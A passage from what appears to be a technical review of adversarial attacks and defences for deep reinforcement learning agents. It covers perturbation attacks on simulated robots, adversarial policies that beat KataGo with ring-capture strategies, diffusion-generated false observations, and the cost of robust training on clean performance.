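$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. The actions in the first term come from the attacked policy, but both averages run over the states that the agent visits without an attack. The first average would give the loss exactly if it ran over the states that the attacked agent visits. An attack that changes the agent's actions also takes it to other states, and the second term makes up for this difference. RADIAL's penalty corresponds to the first term and the SA penalty to the second, so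 RADIAL alone does not limit the second. A similar bound holds for WocaR-RL. Like the earlier limit on the damage, the bound is too loose to predict an actual return.

Missing add-ons can't explain all the low scores. SA regularisation has no add-ons, and its worst return on Walker2d was 401, compared with 1,042 in 2022. When Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA without memory or penalty in 2021, its returns under attack were 2,170 on HalfCheetah and 2,213 on Walker2d. In 2026 they were 343 and 222, even though the clean return on HalfCheetah had barely changed. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that adversarial training protected robot controllers inconsistently.

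The old and new tests also differ in more than the strength of their attackers. SA regularisation and RADIAL both scored much higher on HalfCheetah in 2026 than in 2022, which more attackers can't explain. The newer test uses a later version of the simulator and picks agents differently. Zhang and colleagues reported the median of 21 agents, and Liang and colleagues a middling one of 30. Andam and colleagues searched over training settings, discarded agents that did badly in a short test, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best. Using the same attackers to choose the agent and to score it inflates every method's score, especially for a method with many settings to try, such as Advis, which also had a choice of three losses.

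The ATLA agents also had less training than in the older studies, which trained them for 5 million steps on these robots. This may not matter much, because when Liang and colleagues cut the training to 2 million steps, ATLA's worst return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,576 to 1,856, still far above 343.

The companion paper also shows the danger of relying on a single attack. It introduces a family of methods that raise the weight of the robustness penalty during training when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a tolerance, such as 20% of the clean return, and lower it when the loss is smaller. On every robot, a member of this family had the best worst-case score of the eight methods tested, with 4,802 on HalfCheetah, 1,487 on Hopper and 4,644 on Walker2d. However, the version built on RADIAL scored 4,681 on HalfCheetah under Robust Sarsa, the attack used for screening agents, but 3,728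 under the older learned attacker.

### An attacker who knows about the detector and denoiser

The agents in these tests have no separate defence that an attacker could overlook. Xiong and colleagues use a separate detector and denoiser, which they first tested against static attackers, meaning ones that don't adapt to the defence.

Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with four adaptive attackers. The two gradient attackers and the planner now computed their changes through the denoiser and the policy together, with an extra term meant to counter the detector. The learned attacker trained with the whole defence in place. The table shows the percentage change in each defended agent's return from its return under the static version of the same attack.

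| Agent | Preferred action | Action value | Learned attacker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | +63 | +6 | +17 | +4 |
| Hopper, PPO | −16 | −18 | −12 | −11 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | +19 | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Walker2d, PPO | +12 | −18 | −16 | +17 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | −14 | +6 | +8 | +3 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | −23 | +10 | +17 | +20 |
| Ant, TD3 | −28 | −17 | −14 | −18 |
| Ant, PPO | −24 | +40 | +11 | −22 |
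| Humanoid, TD3 | +9 | +28 | −3 | −6 |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28 | +23 | +1 | +6 |

The largest loss was 28%, but this is weak evidence for the defence because the return went up in 23 of the 40 cases. An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge and use the static attack, so a competent one should do at least as well as the static attack. The increases therefore mean that the adaptive attackers failed to find changes that Xiong and colleagues already had.

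It is fairer to take the lower of the two returns for each attack. By that measure, the lowest return fell for 4 of the 10 agents, by at most 17%. The TD3 agent's lowest return on Ant, for example, fell from 2,137 to about 1,770. These figures are still only upper limits on the worst-case return, which is probably well below them.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of the attacker's task, since the attacker has to mislead the policy and the detector at once, and the detector and denoiser contain random elements. But the randomness is a modest obstacle, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

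There may also be a mistake in the attack. To avoid the detector's alarm, an attacker should make $\lVert \det(\hat{o}) - \hat{o} \rVert_\infty$ small, where $\hat{o}$ is the observation the detector receives and $\det(\hat{o})$ is its reconstruction, and the main text of the paper describes an attack of this kind. The appendix instead has the attacker make $\lVert \det(\hat{o}) - o \rVert_\infty$ large, where $o$ is the true observation. Since $\hat{o}$ and $o$ differ by at most the budget,

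$$\lVert \det(\hat{o}) - \hat{o} \rVert_\infty \;\ge\; \lVert \det(\hat{o}) - o \rVert_\infty - \epsilon$$

and an attacker who follows the appendix will tend to set off the alarm it is supposed to avoid. If the experiments used that version, they say little about an attacker who evades the detector.

The timing of the attacks also leaves room for doubt. The attackers altered observations only when the agent's estimated value was below a threshold. Xiong and colleagues had tuned that threshold to do great damage with few altered observations, but altering more might work better against a denoiser that uses past observations.

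### What an adequate test requires

To test defences convincingly, researchers have to search for attacker settings separately for each defence, use several types of attack, and publish the ranges they searched. The number of attackers matters less than whether the lowest return found has levelled off. Researchers can check this by plotting the lowest return so far against the number of settings tried. If it is still falling at the end, the search was too short.

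When a defence includes a filter, a detector or a memory, the attacker should have access to every such component and compute its changes to the input through all of them. Access to the memory can matter a lot, as Venkatesh and colleagues showed with belief-aware attackers. The test should also keep the static attack as a check. If the adaptive attack does less damage than the static one, the researchers need to fix the adaptive attack before they draw conclusions from it.

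Results should also include an undefended agent, which the Advis comparison lacks. Without one, a high return under attack may only mean that the task is hard to attack. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, attacks did great harm in a moon-landing task but little in a motorway task. They conclude that researchers need to test in several environments and check performance without an attack. Even then, a good result in simulation may not carry over to practice. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that many defences have proved effective only in controlled experiments.

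Training runs differ so much that testing one agent per method isn't enough, and the attackers used to choose an agent should not also be used to score it. The computation required is a serious obstacle: testing 21 agents per method against the full set of attackers, with six methods and three robots, would take more than 500,000 CPU-hours.

An attacker with a copy of the agent can search for attacks in a simulator, and then needs only the single best result. Without a copy, the attacker would have to search on the real system. In the Advis test, the attackers trained by reinforcement learning needed about 3.8 billion steps per agent, some 1,900 times as many as the agent's own training. Few outsiders could run someone else's robot that often without being noticed.

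Researchers can avoid much of the computation by testing in stages, as Andam and colleagues did when they screened agents against 20 randomly chosen attackers before the full test. One successful attacker is enough to reject a defence, so only agents that survive the screening need the full test.

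## Does protection against one attack carry over to another?

An agent that withstands the attacks used in its training may have learned something general about deceptive situations, or it may have learned to resist only those attacks. Researchers can test this by training a new attacker against the finished agent or by using a kind of attack its designers did not plan for. Much of the best evidence comes from games, where the attacker is an opponent that has no access to the agent's sensors and can influence the agent only by making moves.

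### Opponents that win by lying down

Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained them for two-player contests between simulated robots, including a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. The agents under attack had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponent. The attackers trained with PPO for 20 million steps. They could observe what the agent did but had no access to its network.

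In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the games. The trained attacker won 86% while lying contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the games, so an unfamiliar posture alone was not enough to beat the runner.

To check how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's readings of its opponent's position with fixed, typical values. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but it won 99% against the attacker. The attacker's earlier wins had therefore depended on what the runner observed of its opponent, even though those observations were accurate.

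Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner. Training it only against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Training it against both made it about as resistant to the attacker, and it lost 57% of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48% before retraining.

Gleave and colleagues repeated their attack on both runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. This time they won by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers concluded that retraining had protected the runner against confusion and had forced the attacker to use physical contact. They hoped that repeated retraining against a changing pool of opponents would protect an agent more widely, but one round of retraining in one game could not show whether it would.

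### KataGo and the ring of stones

Researchers later tested the idea on KataGo, a far stronger agent and the best Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few dozen visits, recent versions already play better than any human.

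*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo that was first released in 2022. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

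They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different exploit, which became known as the cyclic attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, unpatched KataGo lost 97% of its games to this attacker. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72%.

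The attacker loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer David Wu began training the program against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, this was enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits.

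Wang and colleagues then continued training their attacker against the newer networks, for about half as long as its original training. It won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 with 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to defend the positions it had trained on without learning that a ring of stones can be captured.

### Three attempts to harden a Go program

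*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of defences against such attacks. They argue that Go ought to be a favourable case for defence, because the program is far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can explain the defence against the cyclic attack to a beginner. They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

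KataGo's developer was already using positional training. By December 2023, the share of games that started from special positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent, and KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network and a stronger one from May 2024.

In iterated training, the program and the attacker take turns training. The program plays 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate stops rising. The attacker then trains against the improved program. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of this. The method closely resembles alternating training with a learned attacker on simulated robots.

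The remaining defence uses a different type of network. KataGo and the other programs that fell to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

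The table shows how often the attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by FAR.AI, the research institute that led it.

| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
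| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack in the first row, which doesn't involve rings, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one in return. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, so KataGo can't recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack took 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, but it works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

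In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which built a larger, longer ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

After iterated training, the program usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds if it used at least 16 visits, but the attacker from the final round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker is a more realistic test because an outsider would not have access to the intermediate versions of the program. It found its own variant of the ring with less than 5% of the computation that went into the program. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4% of games and stopped improving.

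The vision transformer was vulnerable too. Even the original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the vulnerability. They suspect self-play, in which a program always plays an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training methods that maintain a varied population of players, but did not test them.

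The rings in these Go attacks differ only slightly to a person, and someone who can defend against one can defend against the others. The programs, however, had to learn the variants more or less separately. Training against a fixed attack worked well, but protection against new attacks was partial and depended heavily on how deeply the program searched.

### Newer tests outside Go

No later published test appears to show a KataGo network withstanding newly trained attackers, and newer results from other settings are similar. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in a contest but influence the agents competing in it through the shared environment. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft II, retraining raised the competing agents' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%,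 but cut their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

Peng and colleagues also tried two published defences on a simpler map. CAMP, which was designed for altered observations, left the agent with a win rate of 6% under attack, so protection against false inputs did not carry over to misleading behaviour. PATROL, which was designed for adversarial policies in two-player games, kept the win rate at 82%. That fell to 38% when the team both retrained the attackers and changed how many there were, so the result doesn't show how much damage the retraining did by itself.

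In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. Over eight generations, the defender adapted to some attacks while others continued to succeed. In the humanoid test, the attackers began to target the new defence in the fifth and sixth generations. The experiment had one run per robot, and both sides revised software instead of retraining a policy.

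### False images that look real

For observation attacks, the corresponding question is what happens when the attacker exceeds a small perturbation budget. Even a change of 15/255 per pixel only makes a street scene look noisy, without moving the pedestrians in it.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* drops this limit. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal play to generate images that look real but lead the agent to act badly. One version stays close to what has happened but changes an important detail, such as by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the agent an invented sequence of events, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing. The attacker has full access to the agent and its defences.

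The table gives average scores over ten runs with every frame attacked. "Detail" stands for the first version and "story" for the second. Without an attack, an undefended DQN agent scores 21 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Defence | Pong, detail | Pong, story | Freeway, detail | Freeway, story | AirSim, detail | AirSim, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
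| SA regularisation | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-RL | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Belief-enriched | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In Pong, Sun and Zheng's belief-enriched agent withstood a conventional attack with a budget of 15/255, but lost almost every point when an attack showed the ball in a false position. The false image looks normal, so it contains nothing for the agent's image filter to remove. In Freeway, SHIFT's invented sequence changed this agent's action in 51% of frames, compared with 3% for PGD at 15/255.

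Some protection carried over. In AirSim, both diffusion-based defences scored roughly twice as high as the undefended agent when the attack changed only a detail. DMBP may have benefited from its model's memory of earlier frames, but the belief-enriched agent's image filter uses no history, so memory can't be the whole explanation. No defence scored higher than the undefended agent against the invented sequence. The Freeway scores of around 20 are hard to interpret, because WocaR-RL had already earned about that much by always moving forward.

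These results also suggest that better training can't teach an agent to detect a series of plausible false images, because the images contain no sign of an attack. Havens and colleagues had foreseen this limit. To work out the true state of its environment, the agent would need other information, such as a reading from a second sensor or an unexpected reward.

Existing attacks do not quite reach this limit. According to the SHIFT paper, a single true frame can expose an invented sequence, and a pedestrian who suddenly disappears breaks the continuity of the scene. The paper describes three properties an attacker would like to combine: changing the meaning of the image, fitting the agent's history and staying close to the true scene. Each known attack achieves at most two. A defender who checks continuity may therefore still be able to detect an attack, but the main experiments did not include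 a detector such as visual foresight.

### Moving an onion

An attacker may also change the environment before the agent starts, so that the agent receives accurate observations of a situation it has not met in training. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this attack in a version of Overcooked where one agent controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. The attacker may make up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each change could also happen in normal play, and none makes the task impossible.

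The natural defence would be to practise in the altered kitchens. But an agent that serves no soup there has no reward to learn from, the problem that Schott and colleagues also tried to solve. Wang and Liu's method, Boosted Adversarial Training, deals with it in two stages:

1. The program records the trained agent in the normal kitchen and estimates what it would have observed if the objects had been in other places. Supervised learning then trains the network to act on these altered observations roughly as it did before.
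2. The agent practises with ordinary reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.

If the agent copied its old behaviour exactly in the first stage, it would learn to ignore the objects. Wang and Liu therefore soften the action probabilities that the network has to match, and let its value estimates differ from the old ones by up to 5% without penalty. This stage only gives the agent a workable starting point, and the second stage is meant to teach it to deal with the changes.

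They compared the method with additional ordinary training, RADIAL, and practice from varied starting positions without the supervised stage. The table shows the scores averaged over six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

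Random changes to the kitchen alone lowered the ordinary agent's score by almost nine tenths, so they can do nearly as much damage as an attacker. RADIAL helped a little but lowered the normal score by a third. It had trained the agent for changes of up to 1/255 in each input, and an onion on a counter presumably changes some inputs by much more.

Varied starts account for much of the improvement, and on two of the six layouts they protected the agent against the attack better than the full method did. This suggests that wide experience matters at least as much as the supervised stage. Wang and Liu used the same attack algorithm to generate the altered kitchens for training and testing, and they used only one game. Their results show that an agent can learn to handle this kind of change, but not that the protection extends to other kinds.

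### Brighter screens and tilted pictures

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Ezgi Korkmaz reports that robustly trained agents cope worse than ordinary ones with a slightly brighter or tilted picture, which suggests that robustness to small changes is not a general skill. Korkmaz compared ordinary DQN agents with agents trained by SA regularisation and RADIAL, and altered their images with simple transformations that need no knowledge of the agent.

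The clearest example is a change in brightness. When Korkmaz raised every pixel by about 3 to 20, on what appears to be the usual scale of 0 to 255, the robustly trained agent lost almost all of its score, while the ordinary agent's score hardly changed. This is surprising because PGD can ruin an ordinary agent by changing each pixel by at most 1 on that scale.

Korkmaz attributes the difference to the spatial frequency of the changes. Gradient attacks mostly add fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel, whereas a change in brightness affects large areas evenly. Training that concentrates on fine detail may make an agent more sensitive to broad changes. To support this, Korkmaz measured which frequencies each kind of change affects, but did not train agents against one range of frequencies to see whether they became weaker in another.

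The evidence is also less uniform than the conclusion suggests. In a separate comparison on Pong and BankHeist, Korkmaz used fixed settings strong enough to make the ordinary agents lose nearly all their score. The robustly trained agents mostly failed as well, so most of these tests can't show which kind of training is better. The main exception favours robust training, because blurring the image in BankHeist cost the ordinary agent 98% of its score and the agent with SA regularisation less than 1%. The case against robust training depends on the experiments in which Korkmaz varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

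Diffusion-based cleaning worked better against such changes. In the SHIFT experiments on Freeway, the belief-enriched agent scored 27.2 with images rotated by one degree and 26.8 with images shifted by one pixel, compared with 29.0 under PGD at 15/255. Pulling an image back towards normal frames can apparently correct a slight rotation, even though the designers had prepared the defence for noise.

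Korkmaz also objects to the attack budget itself. Keeping the change to each pixel small is supposed to keep people from noticing it. To test this, Korkmaz used a measure of perceptual distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. In Pong, the distance from the original was 0.61 for an optimised attack and 0.014 for a slight change of perspective. The agent lost more than 99% of its score in both cases. By this measure, research limited to small pixel changes misses some of the least noticeable changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that certified training limits how well agents generalise.

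### What can be said for small changes

Researchers who work with small changes have a good answer to part of this criticism. A budget of 1/255 is the same in every laboratory, so different teams can test their defences under the same conditions. Realism is much harder to define. The SHIFT paper calls an image realistic if it is close to a state the game can produce, but nobody can list all those states. SHIFT therefore measures realism by how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the image, and another autoencoder might give a different result. Wang and Liu count misplaced objects, which is as precise as a pixel budget, but the count must be redesigned for each environment.

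Any defence needs some limit on the attacker. Allowing only small changes keeps the true state near what the agent observes, which gives the agent something to reason from, and it also permits proofs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes a cycle in which each defence answers a particular attack and the next attack gets around it. A certificate ends this cycle for changes within the budget. If a Pong agent has a certified action at 1/255, raising the brightness by one step can't change that action. But the certificate doesn't cover an increase of three steps or a ball that appears in another place. Protection carries over completely between attacks within the budget, but experiments with attacks outside it show anything from a modest benefit to real harm.

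Repeated training may also make attacks require more computation, even if it never stops them all. The best evidence comes from Go, where attacks are not limited to small changes in pixels, so it supports repeated training but not as a defence against such changes. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, despite using 1,401 GPU-days of computation. By contrast, the first cyclic attacker quickly progressed from beating the original KataGo with weak search to beating it with deep search. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them.

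At low search, however, hardening the program did not increase the computation needed to attack it. The new attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computation, less than the first attacker had needed to learn to beat the original program. Attack methods are also starting to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without training an attacker, finds situations in which a game-playing agent fails.

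The difficulty of discovering an attack matters less once somebody has published it. Human experts can play the cyclic attack from memory, so the next attacker needs almost no effort. But a known attack is also the easiest kind to train against, as KataGo's developer showed using 0.08% of the program's games. Repeated training is therefore most useful for a system whose owner can notice new attacks and update it quickly. It helps much less if an agent must work unchanged for years, or if a single successful attack would be a disaster.

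## What a defence costs when nobody is attacking

An agent may work for years without meeting an attacker, but its defence still has drawbacks. The agent may earn a lower return on clean inputs, take longer to train or need more computation for each decision.

Researchers disagree most about whether a defence must lower the clean return, the total reward an agent earns when nobody is attacking. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues showed that a task with an attacker may have no policy that is best from every state. Later work often treated clean and attacked return as conflicting goals and looked for a compromise. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that in most tasks the policy that is best without an attack is also best under one, so no compromise is needed.

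### When the best policy is already robust

Their argument rests on a consistency assumption: every observation the attacker may show has the same best action as the true state. With $\pi^*$ for the policy that is optimal without an attack,

$$\pi^*(\hat{s}) = \pi^*(s) \quad \text{for every } \hat{s} \in B(s)$$

The attacker can then change this agent's observations but not its actions, so its return under attack equals its clean return. No policy can earn more under attack, because $\pi^*$ already earns the most the environment allows.

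The three-state circle violates the assumption, since the agent should move in S1 and stay in S2. The narrow bridge violates it too, because if a small error can make even a perfectly trained agent step off the edge, two positions within the attack budget must require different steps. The agent at the two bridges therefore has to give up 3 points of clean return to gain 6 under attack. Much of the dispute is therefore about how common such states are.

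Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that the assumption that small perturbations leave the best action unchanged fails only close to states where two actions are equally good or where the action values jump. Suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the best action is left below 0.5 and right above it. If an attacker can shift the observed state by up to 0.01, only the states between 0.49 and 0.51, or 2% of the line, violate the assumption.

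States where two actions are nearly tied for best usually lie along a whole surface, so their share shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. One estimate for a state with $d$ inputs is around $\epsilon^d$, or almost zero, which would be correct if ties occurred only at isolated points. An agent may also spend much of its time near ties. For example, a well-balanced pole stays near upright, where the best push changes direction. A single wrong push does little harm there, but an attacker can repeat it.

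The assumption that a small change to the input leaves the right action unchanged is most plausible for images and very small perturbation budgets. Changing the pixels of a Pong frame by one step of brightness doesn't move the ball, but on a 5-by-5 grid, an error of one cell often changes the best move.

Even if the best policy is robust, ordinary training produces fragile agents, which Li, Zhang and colleagues blame on the way training measures error. A DQN reduces its average error, which can be low even when errors in small regions are large. As an invented example, suppose going right is better than going left by 1 everywhere on the line. The network has learned this except in strips 0.0001 wide, one every 0.02, where it overestimates left by 2. The average error for left is only 0.01, and the agent goes the wrong way in just 0.5% of states. But an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can reach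 a strip from anywhere on the line. If the largest error were below 0.5, no observation would make the agent go left.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore concentrates on the largest errors:

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \Big|\, r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i,a') - Q(\hat{s},a_i) \Big|$$

The difference inside the bars is the usual DQN error, calculated at the observation within the budget that makes it largest. The weights $\alpha_i$ give more influence to the samples with the largest errors. The table shows clean scores, then scores under ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. In the rows marked "search", training used a gradient search to find the worst observation, and in the row marked "bounds" it used convex relaxation.

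| Training | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 33.9 / 0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA regularisation, search | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| SA regularisation, bounds | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN, search | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |

CAR-DQN lost less than 1% of the clean score on BankHeist and none of it on the other two games. Its higher clean score on RoadRunner may partly reflect longer training, because the defended agents started from an ordinary agent that was already trained and then trained for another 4.5 million steps.

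These results support the view that agents can be made robust with almost no loss of normal performance in Atari games at this budget, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. In another test on RoadRunner, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave all samples equal weight but kept the search for the worst observation, and the agent still scored 36,760 under PGD. An agent trained on the ordinary average error scored 0. Most of the protection therefore came from checking nearby observations, which earlier defences also do. The version closest to the theory, which uses only the sample with the largest error, scored 24,540. The main tests also used only attacks that work one frame at a time.

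*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the theoretical argument to methods that learn a policy directly.

### Why training can still lose return

Robots trained with PPO fit the theory less well. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with max-min training, which tries to raise the return under the most harmful attack. In the paper's theory, both kinds of training have the same best policy because the attacker may use only observations that leave the best action unchanged. The experiments used the usual attack budgets, which do not guarantee this condition.

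Max-min training lowered the return without an attack (the clean return) by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. It also made the agents far more robust, raising the lowest return under attack on Ant from −3,107 to 1,648. On Humanoid, which has the most inputs, the max-min agent barely learned the task, with a clean return of 551 compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO.

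Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the loss to the path training has to take. PPO improves a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small step improves, even if a much better policy exists. An attacker lowers the value of fragile policies far more than that of robust ones, so if the route from one robust policy to a better one passes through fragile policies, training may never reach the better one.

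They illustrate this with two states, poor and good, and two actions, which can be thought of as working and resting. In the poor state, working gives a reward of −0.45 and leads to the good state with probability 0.3, while resting gives −0.1 and leads there with probability 0.01. In the good state, both actions give 0.5, but the agent stays there with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.01 if it rests. The discount factor is 0.9, and the attacker may show the agent either state at any time. The values below are averages over the two starting states.

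| Policy | Clean value | Value under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work only in the good state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Work only in the poor state | −2.09 | −2.09 |

The best policy is to work in both states, so the consistency assumption holds and robustness should not reduce performance. An ordinary agent that starts by always resting can easily reach this policy by learning to work first in the good state, which raises its value to 0.22, and then in the poor state.

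Under attack, the first of these steps makes things worse. As soon as the agent works more often in the good state than in the poor one, the attacker can swap the observations so that the agent works at the wrong times. The agent could prevent this by working with the same probability in both states. But as that probability rises from 0 to 0.35, the agent's value falls from −0.65 to about −0.94, and it doesn't get back to −0.65 until the probability is about 0.63, so an agent that takes only steps that help immediately keeps resting. In the experiment by Li, Lv and colleagues, about a third of starting policies got stuck this way.

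The example proves that training can lower return even when the two goals agree, but it doesn't prove that this explains the whole loss on robots. The loss also depends on the training method. When Zhang and colleagues tested their alternating training in 2021, it lowered the clean return by only 14% to 30% on the same four robots, even for agents without memory. The max-min agents of Li, Lv and colleagues gathered experience from true observations, and the program then searched for a harmful observation for each recorded state.

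### A less harmful attacker in training

Their remedy, BARPO, instead has the attacker in training show the agent the observation that changes its action probabilities most, whether or not the change does harm. SA regularisation looks for the same observation but penalises the change in probabilities, while BARPO trains the agent to act well on that observation.

In the two-state example, this attacker always swaps the observations if the agent treats them differently. The agent can then improve step by step until it works in both states, as in ordinary training with the state names exchanged.

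The full method also adds the ordinary PPO loss. The table gives clean returns and the lowest returns under six kinds of attack. Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 agents for each method and reported the median agent.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
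| SA regularisation | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| BARPO without PPO loss | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BARPO with PPO loss | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The full method's clean return was 4% lower than ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Ant, and no lower on the other two robots. Adding the PPO loss to max-min training worked less well. On Ant, it restored the clean return but lowered the worst return from 1,648 to 1,185, so the change of attacker seems to matter.

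BARPO reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. On Ant, the smallest weight on the robustness term gave a clean return of 5,596 and a worst return of 439. Raising the weight to 0.3 gave 5,557 and 1,413, and raising it to 1 gave 5,024 and 2,825. The first increase lowered the clean return by less than 1%, and the second lowered it by about 10%. The pattern was similar on HalfCheetah. Advis showed the same trade-off on Hopper in the tests by Andam and colleagues, with the highest worst-case return of the six methods and the lowest clean return.

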